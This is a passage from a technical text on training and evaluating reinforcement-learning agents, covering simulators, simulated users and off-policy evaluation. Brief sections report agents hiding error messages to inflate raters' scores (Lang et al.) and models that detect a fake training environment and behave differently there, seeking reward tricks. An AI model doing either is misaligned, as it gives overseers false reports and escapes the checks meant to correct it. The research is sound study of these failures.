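Suppose half of the subscribers received an offer and 2% of those recipients left. With Γ = 1.5, the probability that staff sent an offer to any given subscriber could have been anywhere from 40% to 60%. In the worst case, the subscribers who would leave had only a 40% chance of getting an offer, so churn under Send would be 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times the logged rate, or 2.5%. Send would then be worth $719.4, still more than Hold. With Γ = 2, churn could be 3% and Send worth only $629.7, which is less than Hold.

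This calculation assumes that the hidden reason is independent from month to month. It also requires a Γ large enough to cover the hidden reason's influence on past decisions. In the example, staff knew each subscriber's type and always acted on it, so no finite Γ is large enough. An analyst who chose 1.5 would report that Send is worth at least $719.4, when it is worth $599.6. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the people who made the decisions when choosing Γ.

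Bounds also widen quickly when a hidden variable influences many decisions. In an example adapted from Namkoong and colleagues, half of a firm's customers are happy, and offers have no effect on anyone. Each month, staff send an offer to each happy customer with probability 58.6% and to each unhappy customer with probability 41.4%. Among customers who received an offer twelve months in a row, the happy ones outnumber the unhappy ones 64 to 1, so a standard estimate would be that constant offers make 98.5% of customers happy.

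The bounds are more useful when hidden information affects only one decision. For example, a manager might use judgement to admit customers to a programme, after which software follows recorded rules. Namkoong and colleagues simulated a medical version, in which doctors use unrecorded information only when first deciding whether to give antibiotics for sepsis. Their method could identify the better treatment policy up to Γ = 5.6, while a cruder bound could no longer do so at 1.75. Even so, Kallus and Zhou recommend using such analyses to decide what data to collect next or whether to run a randomised trial, not to replace either.

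### Testing the records

Before training, a team can check whether older observations still help to predict the next one. Shi and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. One model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and another predicts the previous observation from the same inputs. If older observations add no useful information, the two models' errors are unrelated. The test checks for a relationship between the errors, and it remains valid when one model is systematically wrong, as long as the other is accurate.

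If the test rejects the Markov property, the team adds the previous observation and action to the state and tests again, repeating until the state passes. If even a long history fails, the problem is probably partially observable in a way that no fixed number of past steps can correct.

Shi and colleagues applied this test to eight weeks of hourly data from six people with diabetes. The state was blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The test rejected histories of one, two and three hours but not four. They then trained policies with histories of one to ten hours and estimated their values on other patients' data. Four hours scored best, at −52.6, while one hour scored −90.8 and ten scored −59.6. The clearest result is that one hour is too short. The best length is uncertain because there were so few patients and the scores for two hours (−57.5) and eight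 hours (−54.9) were close to the score for four.

Whether the test can detect a problem depends on how the logged offers were chosen. If staff send offers only to tolerant subscribers, churn is 2% whatever happened earlier, so the test passes even though half of all subscribers would react badly to an offer. Random offers would expose the problem, but detecting it would take a large sample. Churn is 4.0% after a first offer and 3.4% among subscribers who have stayed through fifteen offers, and detecting that difference at two standard errors takes nearly 8,000 subscribers in each group. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that such tests are considerably harder when the state contains continuous variables.

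The next check is whether a feature changes the chosen action. Facebook's Horizon platform measures how much each feature improves predictions. But a feature can improve predictions without affecting any decision, as the feature that identifies a subscriber's type 60% of the time does. A team can train the policy with and without the feature, find the cases where the two policies choose differently, and estimate the difference in value in those cases, preferably with randomised data.

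Finally, the feature must be available when the agent decides. Suppose the training table records how many times each subscriber called support during the month. Touchy subscribers call to complain about offers, so the agent learns that subscribers who don't call are tolerant. But the agent decides on the first of the month, when nobody has called yet. It therefore sends offers to everyone, which is worth $599.6. A milder version occurs when the training table contains yesterday's data but the live system receives last week's. Logging the exact inputs the policy received, with the time of each decision, prevents both mistakes.

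### Language-model agents and their summaries

Language-model agents almost always work with partial observations. Ma and colleagues describe AppWorld tasks as partially observed because the model sees its own actions and the tools' replies but not the full contents of the simulated applications. Much of the model's work is therefore looking things up. In their method, a turn that only reads information earns no progress reward of its own. With γ = 1, it receives the same credit as the turn that follows, so a useful query is still credited for the progress it makes possible.

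These agents use the history as their state, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. A long coding session can exceed this limit, so the agent must drop or condense part of the history. If the condensed version omits that a fix has already failed, the agent can't distinguish this situation from one where the fix hasn't been tried, even though the two need different actions, as in Singh and colleagues' example.

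A common solution is to prompt a model to summarise the session so far. Cursor instead trains Composer 2 to write its own summaries. A training run can consist of several stretches of work, each starting from the summary of the previous one. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. Training therefore makes summaries more likely if they lead to good solutions and less likely if they lose critical information. On hard tasks, Composer often summarises several times.

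Cursor reports that this consistently reduced errors compared with separate prompted summaries and used far fewer tokens. A trained summary works somewhat like a belief state, since it keeps what matters for later decisions. However, training only teaches the model to keep information that helps it earn reward. If a user asks the agent not to touch a certain file and no part of the reward checks this, training does little to make the model keep the instruction in its summary.

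### Raters who see only part of the work

The person or program that assigns the reward may also lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies training on human feedback when the raters see only part of what the agent did. It proves that, under certain conditions, this leads to *deceptive inflation*, where the agent makes its work look better than it is, or *overjustification*, where it does more than necessary to make good work visible. In one example, an agent that installs software hides the error messages, so the rater prefers its failed attempt to one that failed in the same way but showed the error.

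Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and raters give each task 1 point, or 0 if they see an error. The agent averages 0.8 points if it shows its errors and 1 if it hides them. Training therefore favours hiding errors, which doesn't raise the success rate and leaves the firm to find the failures itself. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they all see the same information.

Lang and colleagues show that modelling what the raters could see sometimes recovers the true reward, but in other cases several rewards explain the feedback equally well. It is usually simpler to show raters every command and output, or to test the final state directly, as AppWorld's acceptance checks do. If a test checks whether the software runs, an agent can't pass it by hiding the error message.

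## Matching the training environment to production

An agent can have the right reward and all the information it needs and still learn the wrong policy, because its training environment behaves differently from production. Suppose the subscription service builds its simulator from the records of a quiet season, when subscribers minded offers less and only 2.4% left in a month with an offer. By the time the trained policy goes live, the figure is back to 4%. The simulator values Send at

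25 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.976) = $740.5

which beats $671.1 for Hold, so training delivers Send, a policy worth $504.0. Any estimate below the break-even churn of about 2.75% leads to the same choice. More records from the quiet season wouldn't help, since they would only make the 2.4% more precise.

The choice between Send and Hold is far more sensitive to errors in churn than to errors in revenue. Send would look better than Hold if the simulator understated churn by about a third. The simulator would have to estimate the extra revenue from an offer at more than $13.29, when it is really $5, to have the same effect.

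### The simulation lemma

A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, limits how much a policy's value can differ between two environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. Let V be a policy's value in production and V̂ its value in the simulator, from the same starting state. Then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_r/(1−γ) + γ ε_P R_max/(1−γ)²

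Here ε_r is the simulator's largest error in the expected one-step reward, and ε_P is its largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured in *total variation*, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. All rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

The proof expands V and V̂ by one step. Their difference comes from the error in the immediate reward, the error in the transition to the next state, and the difference in value from that state onward. Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ over all states.

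1. The reward error contributes at most ε_r.
2. Every state is worth between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), so moving ε_P of probability changes the expected next value by at most ε_P R_max/(1−γ). Discounting multiplies this by γ.
3. The difference from the next state on contributes at most γD.

Therefore D ≤ ε_r + γ ε_P R_max/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that transition errors are more serious than reward errors because their effect scales with the square of the effective horizon.

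In the example, ε_r is zero, ε_P is 0.04 − 0.024 = 0.016, and R_max is $25, so the bound is

0.99 × 0.016 × 25 / 0.01² = $3,960

The actual error is 740.5 − 504.0, or about $236. The bound is even larger than $2,500, the value of a subscriber who pays $25 a month forever. One can see why from the exact error, which is

0.99 × 0.016 × 504.0 / 0.03376 = $236

The lemma replaces the $504.0 that a departure costs with the maximum of $2,500. It also replaces 0.03376 with 0.01, which treats errors as building up over 100 months, although the simulated stay is equivalent to only about 30. Together, these two substitutions make the bound 17 times too large.

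Lobel and Parr found a better bound by correcting a flaw in the usual proof, which adds a fresh error of ε_P at every step and eventually misplaces more than 100% of the probability. They track how much probability the two environments still have in common, which can't fall below zero. With correct rewards, their bound is

R_max/(1−γ) − R_max/(1 − γ(1−ε_P))

or about $1,530 here. Nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the environment, because it is exactly right for a subscriber who never leaves in one environment and leaves at 1.6% a month in the other.

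Neither bound would help the service decide whether to trust its simulator, but the lemma does show that it should look for errors in transitions that the new policy makes often and that lead to states of very different value. Average accuracy on past data can hide these errors, as it hid the cost of account credits when few of the logged months included one. To account for this, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also gives a second version of the lemma, which adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. According to the survey, some methods limit the effect of simulator errors by simulating fewer than ten steps at a time.

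### Kinds of mismatch and their direction

A firm can often predict whether a mismatch will make a policy look better or worse than it is.

| What differs | Likely effect on the simulated score | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Errors go both ways, but training favours policies that benefit from them, so the score is too high | Fit the simulator to randomised actions |
| Task mix | Too high if real tasks are harder or vaguer | Sample tasks from production |
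| Tools and latency | Too high if simulated tools never fail or stall | Use the production tools, with realistic failures and delays |
| User behaviour | Usually too high, because simulated users cooperate | Compare with real users, group by group |
| Competitors | Too high if simulated rivals don't react | Train against rivals that learn or vary |
| Drift | Either way, and usually larger as time passes | Put the season in the state, and retrain |
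| Change caused by the policy | Too high if people adapt to their own advantage | Put past actions in the state, and run long trials |

Tool failures can change which policy is best as well as lower success rates. Suppose a coding agent is trained in a simulator where tools never fail. It can follow a plan with 20 tool calls, which succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator, or one with 5 calls, which succeeds 90% of the time. If each call has a 1% chance of failing in production and the agent can't recover, the success rates become 78% and 86%, so the agent would have learned to choose the wrong plan.

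Change caused by the policy is easy to miss because the historical data can be accurate. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week at $10, and each unit costs it $6. It once cut the price to $9 for a week and sold 150, which raised its weekly profit from $400 to $450. A policy trained in a simulator fitted to that week would charge $9 permanently. But if 30 of the extra 50 units went to regular customers who were stocking up, the shop would sell only 120 units a week at a permanent price of $9 and earn $360. The shop would need data on repeated discounts to find this out.

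### Competition and drift in Alibaba's auctions

The Alibaba agents that bid for search advertising, and did better with a shared reward, had to cope with both competitors and drift. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, made each day an episode of 24 hourly steps. Every hour the agent chose a multiplier α, and the software then bid

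α × (predicted chance that a click leads to a purchase)

in each auction. The agents trained on 200 billion simulated auctions. The simulator replayed recorded auctions with different bids, and relied partly on predictions for what a replay can't show, such as whether the user would have bought something.

The table gives the increase in purchases per unit of advertising cost, compared with the platform's existing method of bidding by keyword:

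| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10 ads with no keywords in common, simulated | 98.74% |
| The same 10 ads, live | 35.04% |
| 1,000 ads, live, each agent rewarded for its own purchases | 6.29% |
| 1,000 ads, live, each agent also rewarded for everyone's purchases | 13.01% |

Even without competition between the agents, the simulator overestimated how much each of the ten ads would gain in the live auctions.

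Zhao and colleagues suggest that competition could explain the further drop to 6.29%. An agent that trains alone learns to buy when clicks are cheap, but if a thousand agents learn the same thing, clicks at those times stop being cheap. This is plausible but unproven, since the larger test also covered different ads. The price data don't clearly support it either. Competition should have raised prices, but the agents in the larger test paid 3.36% less per click than the existing method did.

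With the shared reward, the proportion of clicks that led to a purchase rose by 12.62% over the existing method, compared with 3.12% when agents pursued only their own purchases. This is probably because agents with a shared reward left more of the clicks to ads that were more likely to make a sale. The shared reward doesn't seem to have worked by holding prices down, because clicks cost slightly more with it than without it.

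Drift from one day to another reduced performance more than competition did. Zhao and colleagues also trained agents that reacted to individual auctions instead of hourly totals. In simulation, these agents beat the existing method by 250% on the day they trained on, but did 10% worse than it on another day. The hourly agents' gain fell only from 120% to 99%. Individual auctions differ greatly from day to day, while hourly totals follow a similar daily pattern. Hourly steps therefore made the policy somewhat less responsive, but it still worked on another day.

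When a change is predictable, the agent can adapt to it. In the subscription example, sending an offer in a quiet month gains about

5 − 0.99 × (0.024 − 0.02) × 671.1 = $2.34

per subscriber, while sending one in an ordinary month loses $8.29. If the state includes the season, the agent can learn to send offers only in quiet months. If it doesn't, one ordinary month of offers wipes out the gains from three and a half quiet ones.

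*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such problems with racing in the video game Gran Turismo, where an agent beat champion human players. The agent trained entirely in simulation, against varied opponents so that it could handle different driving styles, and needed no further training. This worked because the simulator was highly accurate and the game stayed essentially the same from race to race. Few businesses have either advantage when their agents deal with people, so Gazi and colleagues recommend planning for repeated cycles of deployment, analysis and redesign.

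### How Cursor built its coding environments

Cursor avoided much of the mismatch by training Composer 2 with the same tools and harness that its product uses. Each task runs on a virtual machine that can host a full development environment, including a browser. Some tools, such as semantic search, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company runs a separate copy of its production backend for training.

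A few differences between training and production are deliberate. Cursor checks tool arguments more strictly in training to teach the model to be precise, and removes certain tools from some environments to make the model easier to steer. Such differences are safe if they make training harder and what the model learns still works in production. For example, a model that always writes valid arguments will do no worse when the checks are looser.

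The task mix matters as much as the tools. Cursor chose its training tasks to reflect the most common uses of the product, many of which public benchmarks leave out. It hasn't published detailed statistics for those tasks, but it has for CursorBench, a test set taken from its own engineers' coding sessions:

| | CursorBench | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed in the reference solution (median) | 181 | 7–10 |
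| Length of the request (median) | 390 characters | 1,185–3,055 characters |

Real requests require much more work and include less explanation. In one example, an engineer reports in two sentences that a job failed even though its later attempts succeeded. The cause is a fault in a build tool, but the logs contain unrelated warnings that suggest other causes.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor started from. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, the score rose only from 65.1% to 73.7%. One would expect this pattern if training on realistic tasks helps most with realistic tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Cursor also trained the model further on code before reinforcement learning, and the public benchmark left less room for improvement. Cursor's engineers may also not be typical of its customers.

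A model may notice that its training environment is not production, even when the copy is close. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake, and that it then "has different behaviors during RL than in production". In a fake environment, it may try tricks that raise its reward. Cassano gives no figures for how often this happens.

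If a model recognises the simulator, it can follow one policy there and another in production. Its training score then measures only the first policy. The simulation lemma doesn't cover this case, because it compares the same policy in two environments. Small giveaways, such as an empty commit history or a server that always replies instantly, may therefore matter even if they don't affect the task.

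### Simulated users

A virtual machine can reproduce a programmer's computer, but it doesn't simulate the programmer. Developers usually train and test agents that talk to customers by having a language model play the customer. Several studies from 2026 compare these simulated users with real people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a set of 165 airline and retail service tasks that normally uses a simulated customer. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators, and completed 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers volunteered more information than people, were more polite and rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

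More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically. Asking one model to imitate the human habits the study had found made some of its behaviour more realistic, but task success rates with that model as the customer moved further from those with people. Zhou and colleagues' participants were acting out assigned goals, and real customers may be even less patient.

Simulation can overstate an agent's success rate on some tasks and understate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the retail tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks on which its simulated success rate was 60%, and 30.8% of those on which it had failed every time. The way they chose the tasks probably explains part of the second gap. An agent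 with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks that it can complete will have a simulated success rate of zero.

The simulators also represented some people worse than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A firm that compares only overall averages would miss this difference.

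The most expensive error for a business may be in how simulated customers respond to sales pitches. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen had one language model read the beginning of a real conversation and write the customer's next message, then had another model classify the real and simulated messages. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the two groups hardly differed. An agent trained with these simulated customers would learn to pitch too often.

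Chen's main finding is that the simulator overstates interest more for people who eventually don't buy than for people who do. This is weaker evidence because a real customer often knows privately that they won't buy, while the simulator has only the conversation and a short profile. Even a perfect simulator would appear to overstate the interest of eventual non-buyers and understate that of buyers. The result for sales pitches doesn't have this problem, though it comes from one service and relies on a model's classifications.

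This is the same kind of error as the low churn estimate. If a language model simulating the subscribers halved the extra churn from offers, churn under Send would be 3% and Send would seem to be worth $629.7. The trained policy would still choose Hold, but Hold's apparent lead would shrink from $167.1 to $41.4.

There is less evidence on whether a better simulator produces a better agent. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate users. Agents that trained with it instead of GPT-5.5 scored higher with all nine simulated users in the tests, by 3.4 points on average. This suggests the agents hadn't just adapted to one simulator, but all nine simulated users could be unrealistically patient. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared training with a smaller and a larger simulated user. At first, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, but this pattern disappeared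 with more training, and the differences were within the noise.

An imperfect simulator can still be useful for choosing between agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers before releasing them. The simulated customers write far too much. Only 22% used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. Across four versions of an agent, simulated and real quality scores had a correlation of 0.74. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated sets of four scores would correlate at least that strongly about one time in eight.

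After trying 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, Nubank picked an open-weight model to replace GPT-5.2. The simulation also showed that the new model often failed to look up a card's status, and the team made this failure less frequent by changing the prompt. In a live test, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Some of the study's contributors work for the company that makes the simulator, but the live results are more persuasive because they come from real customers.

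Nubank used its simulator to choose among a few dozen candidates, which exploits the simulator's flaws much less than training does. Training might have found behaviour that pleases customers who write long messages. The simulator also replaced some of the bank's systems with invented replies, so it couldn't test delays, side effects or faults in those systems.

### Choosing among the remedies

The first remedy is to check the simulator against production data not used to build it. The data should come from a different period and include the actions that the new policy will take. If the subscription service sends one offer to each of 600 randomly chosen subscribers in an ordinary month, about 24 will leave, whereas the simulator predicts 14, a difference of two standard errors. The test costs about $5,000 in lost value (600 × $8.29). Choosing recipients at random also avoids the confounding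 in ordinary logs.

Simulated users need a similar test of how they respond to *new* behaviour. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, first checks whether the simulator makes the same next choice as a real shopper in a recorded session. It then lets the simulator run freely and checks whether whole sessions look realistic, since small errors can build up. For coding agents, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) goes further by finding actions that a real user objected to, then replaying the session with one agent that repeats them and another that avoids them. A good simulator should make the session easier for the second agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using separate sets of human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it, for the same reason that one doesn't test a model on its training data.

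If the firm is still unsure about a number in the simulator, it can vary that number between training runs. Suppose the service uses churn of 2.4% in half of the runs and 4% in the other half. The average value of Send is then (740.5 + 504.0)/2 = $622.3, so the trained policy is correctly Hold. It would be Send only if more than 71% of the runs used the lower figure. But varying the number doesn't help if the range is wrong. If the service uses 1.6% and 3.2%, on either side of its mistaken estimate, Send averages about $784 and the trained policy is still Send.

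A *robust* objective is more cautious. It maximises the policy's value in the worst environment within a chosen set:

max over π of [ min over P in the set of J(π, P) ]

Here P stands for the transition probabilities. With 1.6% and 3.2% in the set, Send is worth $599.8 in the worst case, so training chooses Hold, even though the true figure of 4% lies outside the range. But if the optimistic estimate is right and churn under offers stays at 2.4%, choosing Hold gives up $69.4 per subscriber. A very wide set would rule out almost anything the firm hasn't already tried. Robust training therefore makes most sense when a mistake is expensive and hard to reverse, and randomised training when the firm has good grounds for the probabilities it uses.

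Training on live traffic avoids most of the mismatch because it doesn't use a simulator, but every experiment then affects a real customer. If the service started training by sending offers to half of its 100,000 subscribers, it would lose about $415,000 in the first month, over 80 times the cost of the 600-person test. Experiments can also drive some customers away permanently. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a health app whose badly timed messages lead people to delete it, after which the agent can't learn from them.

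Live training is also less efficient than simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped Cursor to train Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that a simulator can run 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, which can then be compared to see which were good for that task. A real user makes a request once, so when an attempt fails, it is harder to tell whether the model did badly or the task was hard. Cassano adds that people won't use a poor model, so it has to be good before it can learn from them. Cursor therefore teaches its models to reason and use tools in simulation, and saves real-time training for models it is already happy to release.

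## Measuring a policy's value before and after release

A live experiment exposes real customers to a policy that may be bad, so a firm usually wants some evidence about the policy first. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's value from data logged under a different policy, the logging policy. It costs little and puts no customer at risk, but it works badly for policies that lead to situations the logs rarely contain. The firm still needs a live test, and the design of that test depends on whether the firm can treat customers separately.

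### Reweighting the logs

Suppose the subscription service sends the offer to a random 20% of 10,000 subscribers and wants to know what share would leave in a month if everyone received it. *Importance sampling* gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the logging policy does. The logging policy μ sends an offer with probability 0.2 and Send with probability 1, so each recipient is counted 1/0.2 = 5 times and everyone else is not counted. If 2,000 people receive the offer and 80 of them leave, the estimate is 80 × 5 / 10,000 = 4%.

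The same idea works for runs of many steps. Let P_π(τ) be the probability of a run τ under policy π, and R(τ) its return. Then

J(π) = Σ P_π(τ) R(τ) = Σ P_μ(τ) × [P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ)] × R(τ) = E_μ[ρ R]

where the sums cover all possible runs. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities. The environment's probabilities appear in both P_π and P_μ, so they cancel, leaving

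ρ = [π(a_0|s_0) / μ(a_0|s_0)] × [π(a_1|s_1) / μ(a_1|s_1)] × …

The service can therefore calculate the weights without a model of its subscribers. But it needs the probability of each logged action, and μ must have had some chance of taking every action that π might take. The weights are wrong if staff chose actions for unrecorded reasons.

Rawat gives an example with twelve logged runs of four steps, in which the logging policy chose between two actions at random. Only one run matched the new policy at every step. That run gets a weight of 2⁴ = 16 and the others get zero, so the estimate is 16 × 2.224 / 12 = 2.97, while the true value is 2.05.

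Two refinements usually reduce this noise. *Per-decision* importance sampling multiplies each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions can't affect it. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. If 2,100 subscribers happened to get the offer and 84 of them left, the plain estimate would be 84 × 5 / 10,000 = 4.2%, while the weighted one would be 84 / 2,100 = 4%. The weighted estimate has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

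### Fitting a model and correcting it

The *direct method* fits a model to the logs and uses it to calculate the new policy's value. For example, an estimated churn of 4% gives Send a value of 25/(1 − 0.99 × 0.96). The method can use every step of every run, which makes it much less noisy, and it doesn't need the action probabilities. But any error in the model carries over into the estimate. In the variant with tolerant and touchy subscribers, churn after a first offer is also 4%, so a model that doesn't distinguish between the two types would value Send at $504.0 instead of $599.6.

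The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, it averages

q̂(x, π) + ρ × [y − q̂(x, a)]

over the log. Here x is the customer's record, a is the logged action, y is the outcome, q̂(x, a) is the model's prediction for that action, and q̂(x, π) is its prediction under the new policy.

Suppose the service's model predicts 3% churn after an offer, but 80 of the 2,000 recipients left instead of the predicted 60. The 20 extra departures, each weighted by 5, give a correction of 20 × 5 / 10,000 = 1%, which raises the estimate to the correct 4%. If the model had predicted 4%, the average error would have been zero, and a wrong weight would not have changed the estimate. But if the model predicts 3% and the service wrongly records the offer probability as 25%, the weight is 4 and the estimate is 3.8%. For longer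 runs, the calculation works backwards from the last step, applying the correction at each one.

The estimator is unbiased if either the model or the weights are right, but it isn't necessarily precise. In one of Rawat's simulations, its typical error was 0.76 when both were right and 0.78 when only the model was wrong. When only the action probabilities used to compute the weights were wrong, the typical error was 6.42, almost as large as the 7.86 when both were wrong.

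Even a perfect model leaves some noise. Saito and colleagues give the variance of the one-step estimate for a log of n customers:

n × variance = E[ρ²σ²] + E[Var(ρΔ | x)] + Var(q(x, π))

Here σ² is how much the outcome varies at random for a given customer and action, Δ is the model's error, and q is the true expected outcome. A better model shrinks only the middle term. The first term is especially large for outcomes that are hard to predict even with full information, such as whether someone is still a customer in a year.

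| Method | What it needs from the logs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Action probabilities, and some chance of every action the new policy takes | Very noisy over many steps |
| Direct method | A state that predicts what happens next, and data near the states the new policy reaches | Errors in the model |
| Doubly robust | A model and action probabilities, at least one of them right | Still noisy when the weights are large |

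### Why long runs are hard to reweight

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy is deterministic. Each step where the logged action matches the new policy's choice doubles the run's weight, and any mismatch makes the weight zero. After H steps, on average one run in 2^H has a weight of 2^H and the rest have zero. The expected weight is 1, but the variance is 2^H − 1, which is 3 after two steps and 1,023 after ten.

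The usual measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each run. It equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single run has all the weight. Suppose the subscription service tosses a coin every month for a year to decide whether to send each of 10,000 subscribers an offer. For evaluating Hold by weighting whole runs, the effective sample size is only about 3, because hardly anyone goes a year without an offer.

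The growth is slower when the two policies are more alike, but it is still exponential. In another of Rawat's simulations, the variance of the weights grew by a factor of about 1.43 per step and reached 5.8 billion after 64 steps. Estimating that variance from 100,000 simulated runs gave a lower figure than the one for 32 steps, even though the true variance grows with every step. The estimate was too low because the runs responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear. A firm can therefore get a misleadingly small error estimate because its log contains none of these runs.

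When the state has the Markov property, one can instead weight each step by how much more often the new policy would visit that state than the policy that collected the data. The variance of these weights was only 6.28 after 64 steps. However, the method has to estimate how often the new policy visits each state, and that estimate depends on a good state description.

Estimates from real logs can be very uncertain. In a health study that Rawat describes, a mobile app randomly decided five times a day for 42 days whether to suggest a walk. Using data from 37 people, the researchers estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would add about 55 steps in the following half hour, or 22%, compared with sending none. The confidence interval included zero, so the logs couldn't establish that the policy increased steps.

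### Random actions and unvisited states

Randomising actions ensures that the logs contain every action, but not that they contain every state the new policy would reach. Rawat demonstrates this with a simulated shop that offers each of 40 successive customers one of six discounts, from zero to 25%. Customers compare their discount with the average of past discounts, so generous offers today make the same offers less effective later.

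The analyst has to rank six policies using 500 logged runs. The best policy usually charges full price, which keeps the average past discount low. The logged discounts were random, so that average settles near 12.5% in the log, and by the end of a run it is almost always between 10% and 15%. The log contains many full-price offers, but nearly all of them went to customers who had come to expect a discount.

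Rawat compared this log with two others. One came from the shop's existing policy with some random discounts added, and the other from a mixture of seven past policies, also with some randomness. The table shows how well each log supported the evaluation, averaged over ten repetitions:

| Log | Best policy's visits below almost all of the log's average discounts | Effective sample size for the best policy | Direct method's rank correlation with true value | Reward lost by choosing the direct method's favourite |
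|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | 75% | 1.5 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Existing policy | 90% | 1.6 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Seven past policies | 0% | 69.0 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Picking one of the six policies at random would lose about 0.20, so the direct method was useless with the random log. The doubly robust estimator was hardly better with that log, but its rank correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.42 with the mixed log.

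The mixed log included past versions of four of the six candidates, an advantage that a firm may lack. One candidate was a newly trained policy with no past version in the log. Its effective sample size was 1.5 even with the mixed log, so importance sampling still couldn't evaluate it. But the direct method's average error for it was only −0.01, because the log now covered the states it visited. Firms should therefore keep logs from old policies, including the action probabilities, and check which states a new policy would reach before they trust an estimate of its value.

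### When the highest estimate wins

The optimizer's curse applies to these estimates too. If ten policies are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $10, the highest estimate is about $15 too high on average.

If the policies differ in true value, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true values have a standard deviation of $5, the highest of the ten estimates will be about $17 above the average, but only 5²/(5² + 10²) = 20% of that lead, or about $3.40, is a real advantage. The firm should confirm the winner's value on fresh data, as with training checkpoints.

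The choice of comparison can also exaggerate a gain. Lee and colleagues point out that a policy that picks a message for each user may beat a single fixed message only because nobody knew which fixed message was best. The policy avoids the risk of sending everyone a poor message, which has some value but doesn't show that different users need different messages. In a simulation designed so that personalisation had no value, they confirmed that such a policy could still appear to benefit from it.

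They also warn about sample size. If the logging system chose among five messages at random, a deterministic policy agrees with the log only a fifth of the time. Small gains may then be undetectable, and a carelessly computed confidence interval can make every candidate look significantly better than the existing system. They treat a good offline result only as a reason to run a live test.

### Choosing a live test

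The best design depends on what the firm can randomise and whether customers affect one another.

| Design | When it applies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The firm can assign customers to policies at random, and one customer's treatment doesn't affect another's | The groups compete for the same stock, drivers or budget |
| Alternating periods | Customers share resources, but effects fade quickly | Effects carry over into the next period |
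| Difference-in-differences | The firm can't randomise, but has a comparison group that moved in parallel before | The groups would have diverged anyway |
| Synthetic control | The policy runs at a few sites, and many other sites have long records | A weighted average of other sites matches the past but not the future |
| Long-run holdout | Effects take months to appear | The holdout group is small, and misses any benefit |

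*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's change. If revenue rises by 8% on products with the new pricing and by 3% on similar products without it, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. Alibaba used this design to test its pricing agents on Tmall because it couldn't legally charge customers different prices at the same time. *Synthetic control* compares the treated site with a weighted average of untreated sites that tracked it before the change.

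When a test alternates between two policies, carry-over from one period to the next can hide much of the effect. Suppose a new dispatch policy raises drivers' income, but the benefit starts an hour after the switch and lasts for an hour after the switch back. With three-hour periods, drivers get the benefit for two hours of each new-policy period and one hour of each old-policy period, so the measured gain is a third of the true one. Discarding the first hour of every period solves the problem here, and the tests of the BCOOLER cooling system discarded two hours after each handover for a similar reason.

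For the subscription service, an A/B test of churn is straightforward. With a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of subscribers in each group should be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

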